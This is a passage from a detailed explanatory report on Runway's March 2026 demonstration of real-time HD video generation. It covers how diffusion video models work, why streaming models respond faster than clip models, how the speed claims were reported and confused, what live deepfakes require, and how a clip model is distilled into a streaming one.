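# Runway's March 2026 demonstration of real-time HD video generation

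## How AI video is made and what "real time" means

In March 2026 the AI video company Runway demonstrated a model that began showing high-definition video almost as soon as a user entered a text prompt. The demonstration ran on NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin hardware at GTC, the chipmaker's yearly conference, in San Jose. New Atlas' *Instant, real-time video AI is now upon us, for better and worse* reported that the first frame appeared less than 100 milliseconds after the prompt and that the model was still unnamed. PetaPixel's *This AI Model Creates Video in Real Time* (2026) included pictures of a woman on screen acting out typed instructions, and raised the concern that someone could use such a figure to scam a person in a live conversation.

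Runway is a New York company that sells video-generation tools to film-makers, advertisers and individual subscribers. It released its first two video models, Gen-1 and Gen-2, in 2023. Gen-4.5, which turns a typed description into a finished clip, followed on 1 December 2025. At its release, Runway (2025) reported that Gen-4.5 led the text-to-video ranking of the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 1,247 Elo points, a score based, as in chess, on many head-to-head comparisons. The company also listed faults: a door might open before a hand pressed the handle, a cup might vanish after something passed in front of it, and a badly aimed kick would too often score a goal. In January 2026 Runway (2026) announced that it had moved Gen-4.5 to Vera Rubin hardware, but neither New Atlas nor PetaPixel identified the model in the March demonstration as Gen-4.5.

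### From noise to pixels

Gen-4.5 is a diffusion model, a neural network that makes pictures by starting with random static and removing the noise a little at a time. The open model Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, follows the standard design, and its technical report, *Wan* (2025), gives enough detail to trace how a video is made from start to finish.

Video models work on compressed video because raw video is too bulky to process directly. A clip of 81 frames at 832 by 480 pixels, about five seconds at Wan's 16 frames per second, contains some 97 million colour values. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, observed that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people can hardly perceive. They trained an autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) compresses an image into a much smaller grid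 of numbers and another (the decoder) rebuilds the image from that grid. Diffusion then runs on the small grid, known as a latent representation. Their paper dealt with still images, and Runway lists it among its own research. Video models also compress across time. Wan's encoder shrinks height and width eightfold each and merges every four frames into one latent frame, except the first frame, which gets its own. The 81 frames become 21 latent frames, which contain about 2.1 million numbers.

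A latent frame in Wan therefore usually represents four consecutive pictures, which do not exist separately until the decoder produces them. At 24 frames per second, four pictures last a sixth of a second, and a system built this way cannot easily react to a user during that time.

The denoising itself rests on a simple training exercise. Wan's developers took the latent x₁ of a real video, drew random noise x₀ of the same size, and mixed the two:

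xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean video). The network receives the mixture and the value of t, and is trained to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the video, by reducing the squared error of its prediction. To make a new video, the system draws fresh noise, computes the predicted direction, moves the latent a short way along it, and repeats until t reaches 1. Each pass is one denoising step. A single large step would be faster but would produce a blur, because the starting noise is compatible with many different videos and the first prediction points towards something like their average. Later predictions become more definite as a composition emerges. Systems commonly use fifty steps. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, used four after distillation, which means training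 a fast model to match the output of a slower one.

The network uses the text prompt at every step. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, 512 of them in Wan. For each small patch of the latent, the network computes a weight for each vector and adds the weighted mixture to the patch. This operation is called cross-attention, and Rombach and colleagues used it to guide image diffusion with text. The network is trained on videos paired with descriptions, so the direction it predicts for "a dog on a beach" leads towards videos with similar captions. The video can't be watched until the decoder turns the latent frames into pixels after the last step.

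### Clip models and streaming models

A clip model works on all the latent frames together. Wan divides its 21 latent frames into 32,760 patches and uses an operation called self-attention to update each patch with information from all the others. Patches in the first frame therefore depend on patches in the last, which helps keep the motion consistent. If a ball ends up in a basket, the network has many steps in which to make the throw at the start fit the landing.

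The same dependence forces the user to wait. After 49 of 50 steps, every frame still contains some noise, the first as much as the last. The final update of the first frame takes the current state of all the later frames as input, so the system cannot finish and send that frame early. NVIDIA's technical explainer *Autoregressive Video Gen* states the rule: "No frame is final until the clip is final." The user can wait minutes or even tens of minutes with nothing to see, then receive the whole video at once, as *Vidu S2* (2026) describes. The wait grows faster than the length of the clip, because the computation for self-attention grows with the square of the number of frames. The user also has no natural way to change the request halfway through, since the sampler is generating one complete clip. Gen-4.5 belongs to this class. Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction*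 (2026) names it as a tool whose output is a finished artifact and explains that current top models generate everything "all at once".

A streaming model makes frames in order, each depending only on earlier ones, and sends them out as it makes them. Mathematically, it breaks the probability of a whole video into a chain,

p(x₁, …, x_N) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

where each x is a frame or a short block of frames. Diffusion still does the work inside each block. But once a block is clean, nothing later can alter it, so the decoder can turn it into pixels at once, and the system can store its intermediate results for reuse while it denoises the next block. "Frame by frame" is often loose talk for this: the streaming model of Yin and colleagues works in blocks of five latent frames.

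In their tests, the original clip model took 219 seconds to produce a ten-second video and showed nothing until it finished. The streaming version they built from it showed its first frames after 1.3 seconds. Generating the frames in order accounts for only part of that difference, because the streaming version also used four denoising steps instead of fifty.

Streaming reduces picture quality. The network can't use future frames, which help a clip model keep motion consistent, and it builds each new frame on its own imperfect output. Small errors in early frames carry over into later ones and grow, a fault known as drift. A face may slowly change shape, or colours may shift. *ABot-World-0* (2026), a report on an interactive video model, describes streaming as trading part of the global context for efficient generation on the fly.

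Runway had already accepted that trade-off before March. Its GWM-1 models, launched in December 2025, generate one frame at a time from past frames and control inputs. According to *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, the company built them by training Gen-4.5 further. In September 2026, Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* described the general approach. The user supplies a first frame and a caption, and the model generates frame by frame with access to all earlier latents. The picture and sound decoders output their results as the model produces the latents.

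### Four measures of speed

Reports on fast video models often confuse four measurements. Time to first frame is the delay between a user's prompt and the first picture. Frames per second, when it refers to generation, is the number of frames the system makes each second, which may be more or fewer than playback needs. Total generation time is the time from the prompt to the last frame. The fourth measurement is the delay between changing the prompt while a video is running and seeing the change on screen.

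If a clip model needs 60 seconds to make a 5-second clip at 24 frames per second (120 frames), it generates an average of 2 frames per second, which is 12 times slower than playback. All the frames arrive together after 60 seconds, so the time to first frame is the same as the total generation time. A user who wants something different has to request a new clip and wait another 60 seconds.

Real-time generation means producing frames at least as fast as they are played, so that a viewer can watch the video while the system is making it. At 24 frames per second, the system has a frame budget of about 42 milliseconds (1,000 ÷ 24) to make each frame. A model that makes four frames together can take four times as long, about 167 milliseconds, and still keep up.

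Now suppose a streaming model delivers its first frame in 100 milliseconds but makes only 10 frames per second. Each frame takes 100 milliseconds, more than twice the budget. The user sees an almost immediate reaction, but then the video stalls or runs in slow motion because playback needs 24 frames per second. The 120 frames take 12 seconds to make, so the system is responsive but not real-time. The 2024 model from Yin and colleagues had the same problem. It showed its first pictures after 1.3 seconds but made only 9.4 frames per second for video meant to play at 12.

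A buffer of finished frames can hide the shortfall for a short clip. In the example, a viewer who waited about 7 seconds could then watch all 5 seconds without a stall. *The Model in the Middle* (2026), a paper on live communication with AI systems, describes this as a direct tradeoff, in which a larger buffer delays the start but reduces missed deadlines. But no buffer is large enough for a conversation of no fixed length if generation is slower than playback.

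High throughput does not guarantee a quick response either. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that makes 30 frames as a single batch in one second. Its throughput is 30 frames per second, but the user waits a full second to see anything. *StreamDiffusionV2* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that time to first frame grows in proportion to the number of frames the model processes together, and that a block of 81 frames took a small model more than five seconds on one high-end chip.

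*Back to Pixels* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the conflict between throughput and response time in two models that let a user steer the camera, both running on the same type of chip. One made 72 frames per second in blocks of 12 and took a median of 495 milliseconds to show the effect of a command. The other made one frame at a time, at 29.4 frames per second, and showed the effect after 34 milliseconds. Both were real-time because their video plays at 16 frames per second. Most of the first model's delay came from waiting for commands. A block could not start until the commands for all 12 frames had arrived, so a command at the start of a block waited 11 more frame intervals, or 688 milliseconds, however fast the chip was.

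Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Sampling in Interactive Video Generation*, split the delay after a new instruction into three parts:

L = R + C + Q

R is the wait before the system can start on the new instruction, C is the time it takes to compute the first new pictures, and Q is the wait until those pictures are played. If new material can enter only between blocks, R and Q together average at least half the length of a block. With three latent frames to a block, four pictures to a latent frame and playback at 24 frames per second, a block lasts half a second, so R and Q add an average of at least a quarter of a second to the computing time. To shorten this wait, Huang and colleagues propose keeping large blocks but replacing the part of a block that the system has not yet committed to playback, so that a new instruction can take effect at the next suitable latent frame.

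The figure of under 100 milliseconds from San Jose is the time to first frame. It doesn't measure how many frames per second the model made or how quickly a second prompt took effect. New Atlas compares the delay to the blink of an eye, which takes 100 to 400 milliseconds, but Chou and colleagues cite experiments in which people steering something by hand noticed delays of about 50 to 60 milliseconds.

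Companies also use "real time" differently. *Vidu S1* (2026), which presents a model for talking avatars, uses it to mean that the model generates video faster than it plays, at 42 frames per second against a playback rate of 30. Runway uses it for models that generate video frame by frame, live, in response to user input, and its definition specifies no frame rate or maximum delay.

### Live deepfakes

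A deepfake is synthetic video, sound or imagery that passes for a recording of a person. The model's speed hardly matters when a deepfake is made beforehand, because the deceiver can wait an hour for a clip and discard the bad ones. A live deepfake is synthetic video of a real or invented person that responds during a conversation. The model has to generate video as fast as it plays, react within a delay the other person will tolerate, and keep the face the same throughout the call, which makes drift a practical problem.

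Face swapping alters the camera image of a real person. The software finds the face in each incoming frame and replaces it with another, keeping the original head position, expression and mouth movements. The shoulders, hands and room stay as the camera recorded them, and somebody has to perform on camera. A second technique generates a whole person from a still picture, without a camera. The model makes every pixel, including parts of the body and background that the picture did not show, and text or speech drives the movement. Runway Characters, a product built on GWM-1, uses this second technique. Runway describes it as an audio-driven model that makes a conversational character from a single reference image.

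Some systems fall between face swapping and whole-person generation. Yin and colleagues add noise to each block of an incoming video and then denoise it under a text prompt, which keeps the original movement but can change the appearance of the entire scene. The March demonstration was closer to whole-person generation, judging by a New Atlas caption that describes a step from a still image to video on demand. A fraud committed with a face swap is poor evidence that criminals can generate whole people live, because most of the picture and all of the acting in a face swap come from a real person.

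Conversation also involves turn-around time, the interval between a person finishing speaking and the generated character beginning to respond. If software composes the replies, it has to recognise the speech, produce an answer and synthesise a voice before the character can respond. A first frame in 100 milliseconds shortens only the video generation that follows. If a human operator speaks through the character, the software does not have to recognise the speech or produce an answer.

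## What Runway and NVIDIA announced and showed

Runway made two announcements about NVIDIA's Vera Rubin hardware in early 2026, about ten weeks apart. In January it reported that Gen-4.5, a model already on sale, ran on the new machines. In March it showed a much faster model running on them. Many later accounts treat the two as one event, which makes it harder to separate the hardware's contribution from Runway's own work.

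### The January port

On 5 January 2026 Runway announced that it had moved Gen-4.5 from NVIDIA's Hopper chips to the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-scale computer with 72 Rubin GPUs, in a single day. Hopper is two chip generations older than Rubin, and Runway presented the quick move as evidence that the new platform was compatible with existing software and ready for commercial work. It also called Gen-4.5 the first video model to run on Rubin.

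The announcement included no speed measurements, such as time to first frame, frame rate or a comparison with Hopper. Runway used the phrase "real-time" only for the Rubin platform and for GWM-1, its family of frame-by-frame models. Fortt Knox's *Cris Valenzuela*, a summary of an interview with Runway's chief executive about the port, mentions early benchmarks with faster inference (running a trained model) and lower hardware requirements. Those improvements still fall far short of streaming, because Gen-4.5 is a clip model on any hardware.

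### The preview at GTC

GTC ran from 16 to 19 March. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, presented Vera Rubin in the keynote on the first day, but NVIDIA's summary of the speech (2026) does not mention Runway. The demonstration probably took place on 18 March. AI Productivity's *Runway and Nvidia Demo Real-Time AI Video Generation Under 100ms* gives that date, but it seems to be based on the New Atlas article, since both misspell NVIDIA's Vera processors as "Vero". New Atlas placed the event "yesterday", so AI Productivity may have only inferred the date from the day that article was published. The date is consistent with gentic.news' *Text-to-Video Model Achieves Sub-100ms Prompt-to-Output Latency* (2026), a machine-written item of 19 March about a post on X that reported the same speed.

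Runway presented the model as a research preview and announced no release date or price. Creators Toolbox's *Runway announces "Real-Time Video Model"*, a newsletter item, gave the same speed as New Atlas. It also reported that Runway had developed the model with NVIDIA and was designing its models alongside NVIDIA's chips.

PetaPixel published pictures supplied by Runway that give the best idea of what viewers saw. One is a grid of fifteen images of a woman with shoulder-length brown hair and a black top, who touches her hair, changes her expression and looks in different directions. In another she stretches one arm upward and the other out to the side, inside a software window with editing tools and a prompt that describes the movement. According to PetaPixel's captions, she acted out the prompts within milliseconds of their entry. PetaPixel also cited the technology site Interesting Engineering,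 which compared the model to a game engine because it streamed frames continuously. Schonauer (2026), in *State of the Art*, quotes the same site's report that researchers from both companies gave the demonstration.

PetaPixel's wording suggests that the user finished and entered an instruction before the woman moved, though some accounts give the impression that the video changed as the user typed. The still pictures also don't show whether each prompt redirected a video already in progress or started a new one. Starting again from a fixed picture is easier, because the model can discard the woman's earlier movement and return to a clean image of her face. Redirecting a running stream, which a live deepfake would require, means joining the new movement to the old one without a visible jump and keeping her face the same throughout the session.

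### The summit in New York

Runway gave a similar demonstration at its AI Summit in New York, probably around the end of March. The newsletter writer jerrodlew (2026) reported on the summit in an issue that also advertised a workshop on 8 April. He or she described a user who made a video and then kept trying new reactions with live prompts, which gave "multiple options from a single process". This sounds more like repeated takes from one starting point than one continuous performance, but the description is too short to be sure. jerrodlew also praised the prospect of generating a video quickly, changing it and then upscaling the final version. Upscaling enlarges a finished video and adds detail, so the writer apparently saw the live video as a draft.

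Richard Kerris, NVIDIA's vice-president for media and entertainment, spoke at the summit. According to Runway's account of the talk, *At Nvidia, the Story Is Becoming the Interface*, he said Runway got its "4.5 software" running on Vera Rubin in a day and called the result a milestone for real-time generative AI. Runway adds that Gen-4.5 had needed minutes to generate a scene three months earlier, whereas "the new model" did it instantly. The article does not explain how the new model relates to Gen-4.5.

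### Which model ran

New Atlas and PetaPixel called the model unnamed, while the jerrodlew newsletter called it Gen-4.5. The available evidence best fits a new streaming model that Runway made by training Gen-4.5 further. This is an inference based mostly on how Runway built its other real-time systems.

The demonstrated model is unlikely to have been ordinary Gen-4.5. A clip model cannot release its first frame until the whole clip is finished, so Gen-4.5 would have had to generate the entire clip in 100 milliseconds. If a clip normally took even one minute, that would require a 600-fold speed-up. PhotoWorkout's *Runway and NVIDIA Demonstrate AI Video Generation in Real Time* gives a much shorter time for Gen-4.5, several seconds per clip, but the new hardware would still have had to make it tens of times faster. Runway was also still using Gen-4.5 in May, two months after GTC, as its example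 of a tool that does not work in real time.

GWM-1 is a more plausible candidate, because it generates frame by frame and responds to a user. But Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes one version that follows speech in conversation, one for exploring scenes and one that follows robot commands. None of these obviously matches a woman who performs body movements described in typed text. Runway had also been using the name GWM-1 since 11 December, so it would have had little reason to show the model unnamed in March.

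GWM-1 is a precedent, however, because Runway had made it by turning Gen-4.5 into a streaming model. In September Runway wrote that its approach to real-time video relied on post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, and named Gen-4.5 as an example of a base. The resulting models start from a first frame and a caption, which is consistent with the still image in New Atlas' account and the typed prompts in PetaPixel's pictures. If the new model was also made from Gen-4.5, that would explain why a partner could loosely call it "4.5 software" while Runway treated it as a new model that had no name yet.

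The September post doesn't mention the GTC demonstration, and the words "such as Gen-4.5" allow for a different base model. The March pictures also don't quite fit the method Runway described in September. In that method, the user chooses the caption at the start, but the woman in the pictures performed a series of prompts. Perhaps each prompt began a new generation from a picture of her, or perhaps the March system could accept a new caption midway. Either is compatible with a model derived from Gen-4.5.

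### How two announcements became one

The confusion between Gen-4.5 and the model shown in March began in January. Runway's text that month mentioned the one-day port of Gen-4.5 next to a sentence about Rubin hardware accelerating real-time generation. TestingCatalog's *Runway launches Gen-4.5 and GWM-1 models on NVIDIA Rubin* then described Gen-4.5 itself as designed for real-time video. Anyone who had read that had good reason to assume in March that the fast model on the same hardware was Gen-4.5.

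RCTV's *AI Video Weekly Roundup* (2026), published on 20 March, correctly reported a new real-time model. It also wrongly claimed that the preview had revealed a "previously unannounced detail", that Runway was running Gen-4.5 on Vera Rubin before the model's public release. Runway had announced the port on 5 January and had released Gen-4.5 on 1 December 2025, with access on all paid plans. RCTV also quoted Cristóbal Valenzuela, Runway's chief executive, but the quotation was about Rubin CPX, a separate NVIDIA chip for video and long inputs.

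PhotoWorkout's speed comparison lists the real-time model and Gen-4.5 separately. But the quotations in its report on the March demonstration come from the January announcement. Valenzuela's remark was about GWM-1, and Kerris' was about video generation and world models in general. The report doesn't give their original date, so they read like comments on the demonstration.

By the time of the summit, Runway and NVIDIA were themselves presenting the one-day port and the real-time result as one story. Kerris went straight from the first to the second, and Runway displayed the figure "1 day" at the top of its account. The jerrodlew newsletter condensed this into the claim that Gen-4.5 now generated video in under 100 milliseconds.

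The evidence suggests that Runway first built a streaming version of its video model. If so, the single day covers only the port of Gen-4.5 to the new rack. Runway has not said how long it took to train the model shown at GTC. Merging the two accounts implies that any company with a good clip model could make it generate video instantly a day after moving it to the new hardware.

### What Runway did not disclose

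The reports from March contain one measurement, the upper limit of 100 milliseconds. They describe the picture only as "HD", which can mean several things. Full HD is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, or roughly 2.1 million in total, but video companies also use "HD" for 1,280 by 720, which has fewer than half as many. Runway uses the term even more loosely. In Runway's *Research Papers*, a list of its publications, a summary from July describes the output of Runway Characters as "HD resolution". 凤凰网科技's *Runway突破实时视频生成瓶颈* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later Runway paper, gives the size as 704 by 1,088 pixels, or about 766,000 in total. The March model's resolution could have been anywhere in that range, and the amount of computation depends heavily on resolution.

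Runway's other real-time systems give some idea of what is likely. The September entry in the table, which Runway presented in *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), is a model for exploring generated scenes.

| System | Date | User's input | Picture size | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWM-1 | December 2025 | Camera movement, speech or robot commands | 1,280 × 720 | 24 |
| Runway Characters | March 2026 | Speech | 704 × 1,088 | 24 |
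| GTC preview | March 2026 | Typed prompts | "HD" | Not disclosed |
| GWM Worlds 2 | September 2026 | Text and camera movement | 720p | 24 |

A reasonable guess is that the preview ran at 720p and 24 frames per second. A research model on a much more powerful machine might have exceeded that, but it might also have fallen short because its developers were concentrating on the first frame.

It is also unclear how much of the rack the model used. New Atlas listed the processors and memory of a full rack, and AI Productivity repeated part of the list, but these product specifications don't show whether one user's video occupied all 72 GPUs or only a few. This matters because the same rack could serve one person or dozens, depending on how many GPUs each video needs. For comparison, 凤凰网科技 reports that Runway Characters originally needed eight of NVIDIA's older H100 chips for a single conversation.

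Runway gave no figure for how long the video stayed stable. GWM-1's stated limit in December was two minutes. According to PetaPixel, Interesting Engineering warned that characters tend to drift from the source picture as generation continues, but it isn't clear whether its writer saw this in the demonstration or was describing a general weakness of such models. The woman looks consistent in a set of still pictures, but they don't show how many minutes or restarts separate one from another.

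The 100-millisecond figure is ambiguous. Before a picture can appear, the system has to encode the prompt, run the denoising steps, decode the result into pixels and send it to a screen. If the computer is in a distant data centre, the round trip alone can take tens of milliseconds. The March reports do not specify which of these stages the figure covers, where the computer was, or whether 100 milliseconds was the slowest, average or best response time.

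The still image adds a further uncertainty, because if a user supplies the first frame, a system can show it immediately without generating anything. The figure is informative only if "first frame" means the first new picture the model made in response to the prompt. Runway may well have meant that, but the reports don't define the term. The company has been more precise about Characters. Its July summary gives 37 milliseconds of model time per frame and distinguishes this from the server-side turn-around time.

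Some readers mistook the 100-millisecond time to first frame for a total generation time. The gentic.news item, for example, compared it with the 30 seconds that other models need to produce a whole clip and calculated a 300-fold improvement.

There is no sign that outsiders tested the model. None of the reports from New Atlas, PetaPixel, RCTV, PhotoWorkout and Creators Toolbox describes a reporter or visitor typing their own prompt. New Atlas named Runway as its source, and PetaPixel credited its pictures to the company. The reports mostly repeat what Runway announced, so their agreement on the figure of 100 milliseconds adds little independent evidence.

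### What one demonstration can establish

A public demonstration can show that something is possible. If a model even once produced a convincing moving person a tenth of a second after a typed instruction, other laboratories know that the goal is within reach. The central claim here is also quite believable, because Runway already had models that generated video frame by frame, it had just started selling one of them, and NVIDIA had publicly associated itself with the result.

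The demonstration does not establish how often the model succeeds, because Runway chose the woman, the starting picture, the prompts and the images it gave to the press. Even if the fifteen images in PetaPixel's grid came from fifteen separate prompts, Runway had not selected them, and all fifteen attempts worked, they could not rule out a failure rate of nearly one in five. A model that failed on 18 percent of prompts would still succeed fifteen times in a row about one time in twenty (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The images may all come from one short session, in which case they are even weaker evidence of how the model handles other faces, harder movements or longer conversations.

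The demonstration doesn't establish the cost either. A company can devote an entire rack to one user for an afternoon at a trade fair, but it can't sell a consumer service that way. The hardware was also scarce. RCTV reported that cloud providers would not have Vera Rubin machines until the second half of 2026. The preview was therefore evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could do in March with NVIDIA's help, but not that an ordinary customer or fraudster could do the same.

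### What became of the model

Runway does not appear to have released the model. In May it pointed customers who wanted real-time video to Runway Characters, which had come out on 9 March, according to *Weekly Gen-AI News for Film and Advertising* (2026), a week before GTC opened. Because Runway Characters featured talking figures, it was closer to the live deepfakes commentators feared than the unnamed model was, and developers could already use it.

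On 3 September, Runway introduced GWM Worlds 2, the later system most similar to the GTC preview. Users steer it with free-form text while the video runs, and it also generates sound. Runway again called it a research preview, and built it for exploring scenes and controlling the subjects in them. A week later, Runway published its post on instant video generation, in which it described its work as research and gave no launch date. It named a short time to first frame as the present focus and streaming video "as you prompt it" as the next step. This description is surprisingly modest if the March model could already do both well. gen-ai.news' *Runway wants to turn AI video generation into a live stream* (2026), published on 20 September, also treated continuous, steerable video as something Runway was still exploring.

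Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* lists dozens of additions between 15 September and 20 November 2026, and none of them is a real-time video model that follows typed prompts. Runway did add a draft mode for Seedance 2.5, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. It quickly produces rough versions at 480p, and users can then enhance their favourite to 1080p or 4K. This shortens the wait between attempts, but users still have to submit a prompt and wait for a clip.

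## Published methods for turning a clip model into a streaming model

Runway has published no paper on the model it showed at GTC. In September 2026, its *Our Research* page listed Runway Characters, GWM Worlds 2 and an experimental model called Solaris as its latest work and had no entry for the March preview. The closest thing to an explanation is Runway's 10 September post, *Towards Instant Video Generation*, which describes how the company turns a clip model such as Gen-4.5 into a streaming model.

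Runway's use of this recipe in March is an inference. The outline is probably right, because Runway had already made GWM-1 from Gen-4.5 and outside researchers had published the main ingredients by June 2025. The details could easily have changed in the six months between the demonstration and the post.

*Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026), a second Runway document, supplies some of the missing details. It describes a model that generates a clickable software interface as live video. The team also started from Gen-4.5 and followed the same stages in the same order: they made the model generate frames in sequence, cut the number of denoising steps, then trained the fast model on its own output.

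### Making the model causal

Runway starts with a finished clip model and retrains it to be causal, which means that information flows only forward in time. The model has to learn the same chain of probabilities as any streaming model, given the user's input c (here a caption and a first picture):

p(x₁, …, x_N | c) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x_{<i}, c)

Here x_{<i} is all the latent frames before frame i, and ∏ᵢ is the product over all frames. The formula involves no loss of generality, since any probability distribution over videos can be written this way. The difficulty is that the network now has to compute each term without access to later frames.

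Solaris adds the user's actions to the conditions on the right-hand side. Alaluf and colleagues feed each click or drag to the model as an input for the next frame, and during training the model receives only actions that have already happened. A language model also writes new text prompts as the session develops. A model made from Gen-4.5 can therefore accept changing instructions mid-stream. This makes it more plausible that the woman in the March pictures followed several prompts in one continuous video, although Solaris came out half a year later.

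To make a network causal, engineers put a mask on its self-attention. Yin and colleagues divided the frames into blocks of k and let frame i use frame j only if

⌊j/k⌋ ≤ ⌊i/k⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With blocks of five and frames counted from 0, frame 7 can use frames 0 to 9 but not frame 10. Inside a block, attention still runs in both directions. The mask leaves the rest of the architecture alone, so the network can start from the weights it learned as a clip model.

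The training method for this stage is called teacher forcing. The system takes a real video, adds noise to frame i, and gives the network the real, clean earlier frames as context. The noise follows the same straight path as in Wan, with the subscript now counting frames:

xᵢ(t) = t·xᵢ + (1 − t)·εᵢ

Here εᵢ is random noise. The network v, with adjustable weights θ, again learns the direction from noise to video, but now it also receives the earlier frames. Training reduces the squared error

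‖v_θ(xᵢ(t), t, x_{<i}, c) − (xᵢ − εᵢ)‖²

This training method is called flow matching. The "teacher" in teacher forcing is the real video, which supplies the correct history at every point, however badly the network would have done on its own. Because the whole history is known in advance, a GPU can train on all the frames of a clip in parallel, which keeps the computing time for this stage relatively low.

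Runway reports that its architecture adapted "cleanly" and kept its strengths, but it gives no scores. Yin and colleagues measured the conversion on an older, smaller model and found some loss of quality even in ten-second videos. Over 30 seconds, their causal model's picture quality fell quickly. Gen-4.5 may have lost less quality, but the only evidence for that is Runway's own statement.

### Reusing past frames with the KV cache

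Causality also saves a great deal of computation. In self-attention, each patch of the video has three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares one patch's query with the keys of other patches to calculate a weight for each patch, then adds up their values using those weights. In a clip model, every patch changes at every denoising step, so the network has to recompute all the keys and values. In a causal model, a finished frame and its keys and values can't change, so the system can compute the keys and values once and store them in a KV cache.

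In NVIDIA's description of the procedure, the model denoises a new block while reading the stored keys and values of the finished blocks and computing temporary ones for the block in progress. Once the block is clean, the system adds its final keys and values to the cache and sends the block to the decoder. Keys and values computed from the text prompt remain valid until the prompt changes. If the prompt changes mid-stream, the cache still holds keys and values from frames made under the old prompt, and these can bias new frames towards it.

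The cache gets large very quickly. NVIDIA gives its approximate size as

M ≈ 2 × L × N × H × d × b

where L is the number of layers in the network, N the number of stored patches, H the number of attention heads (copies of the attention operation that run side by side), d the length of each head's key or value, and b the number of bytes per number. The 2 is there because the system stores both keys and values. Take a model with 40 layers, 40 heads, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number. It needs about 0.8 megabytes for each patch. If a latent frame has 1,560 patches, as in Wan's 832-by-480 videos, that comes to 1.3 gigabytes per latent frame. At six latent frames per second, one minute of video would need about 460 gigabytes, nearly six times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100 chip.

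Most long-running systems discard old frames. They commonly keep a sliding window of recent frames, which preserves smooth motion, and a few permanent entries called an attention sink, which can preserve the look of the opening shot. Memory use then stays constant however long the video runs.

*Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which the model can directly use only the last second of its own video. Its cache has 5,788 places in each layer. The system fills 1,246 of them once, at the start of the session, and the rest hold six latent frames of 757 patches each, equivalent to 24 pictures, or one second of video. Older information remains available only through its traces in that second or through the permanent entries.

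The September post instead keeps every generated latent frame in context "to preserve quality". That is practical for a shot of limited length, but in an open-ended conversation the cache would eventually exceed any machine's memory. The choice affects how a live deepfake could fail. With a one-second window, if a character puts a cup down out of view, the model may have no record of what the cup looked like.

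### Cutting the number of denoising steps

After teacher forcing, the model can stream but is still slow because it needs many denoising steps for each frame. If one pass through the network took 20 milliseconds, fifty steps would take one second. Four steps would take 80 milliseconds, leaving a little time for decoding within the 100 milliseconds Runway claimed in March. The demonstration's actual time per pass is unknown, but this example shows why no streaming system with a fast first frame can use the original number of steps.

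Runway reduces the number to "a few" with distribution matching distillation, which researchers first developed for still images. It uses three networks:

- The student is the causal model that will eventually serve users. It makes each frame in a few steps.
- The teacher is a slow clip model of high quality. Its weights are frozen, and it can look at a whole video in both directions.
- The critic is another diffusion model, which trains continually on the student's latest videos and so learns what the student's output typically looks like.

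The student generates a video x. The system adds fresh noise ε to get x(t) = t·x + (1 − t)·ε, and asks both the teacher and the critic how they would clean it up. It then adjusts the student's weights using the gradient

∇_θ L ≈ E[ w(t) · (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ · ( s_critic(x(t), t, c) − s_teacher(x(t), t, c) ) ]

L measures how far the distribution of the student's noisy videos is from the teacher's (the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over noise levels). ∇_θ L is the direction in which changing the student's weights θ increases L, so training moves the weights the opposite way. E is an average over prompts, noise and values of t, and w(t) sets how much each noise level counts. ∂x/∂θ describes how the student's video changes with its weights, and its transpose, marked by the raised T, converts a desired change in the video into a change in the weights. Each s is a score, the direction in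 which a noisy video becomes more probable according to the critic or the teacher.

The scores are easier to understand as guesses about the clean video. A network that predicts the direction v from a noisy video implies the clean estimate x̂ = x(t) + (1 − t)·v. Written in these terms, the difference between the scores is

s_critic − s_teacher = t·(x̂_critic − x̂_teacher) / (1 − t)²

Training therefore pushes the student's video away from the critic's estimate and towards the teacher's. Suppose the student makes faces slightly too red. The critic has trained on those faces, so it restores a noisy face to a reddish one, while the teacher restores the same noisy face to a normal colour. The difference between the two estimates corrects the student towards less red faces. Once the student's faces have the right range of colours, the estimates agree and the correction disappears. Without the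 critic, training would keep pushing every face towards the most probable one.

The method trains the student to produce videos that resemble the teacher's as a population, without having to reproduce any particular one. A causal student can therefore learn from a non-causal teacher. The teacher can use the end of a generated clip to evaluate its beginning, so the student benefits during training from information about the future that it won't have when generating video in use. Some laboratories, including ByteDance with Seaweed APT2, instead use an adversarial loss to reduce generation to a single step.

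### Real context first, then the model's own

Runway distills the model in two parts, whose names come from reinforcement learning. In off-policy distillation, the student predicts the next frames from real earlier frames, as it did under teacher forcing, and the teacher and critic correct it. Because the student never has to continue from its own output, memory use and the time per training step stay low. Runway describes this part as a good starting point but not enough by itself.

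In on-policy distillation, the student generates a whole sequence, with each new latent frame becoming context for the next, as it will in use. The teacher and critic then evaluate the result. Runway attributes most of its pipeline's gains to on-policy distillation, again without giving figures.

Ordinary flow matching cannot train a model on histories it generated itself, because it needs a correct next frame to compare with the prediction. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout-Marginal Distillation for Long-Horizon Autoregressive Video Generation* that no real continuation exists for a generated history that is slightly wrong. Distribution matching works because it needs only the teacher model's evaluation of the video.

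### How small errors grow

A simple model of drift shows why the choice of context matters so much. Let eₙ be the colour error in latent frame n, on a scale of 0 to 100. Every new frame adds a fresh error δ and inherits a multiple a of the previous frame's error:

eₙ = a·eₙ₋₁ + δ

Suppose δ is always 0.1, far too little for anyone to notice, and the model makes six latent frames per second. The result depends almost entirely on a:

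| What happens to the old error | a | After 1 second | After 5 seconds | After 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
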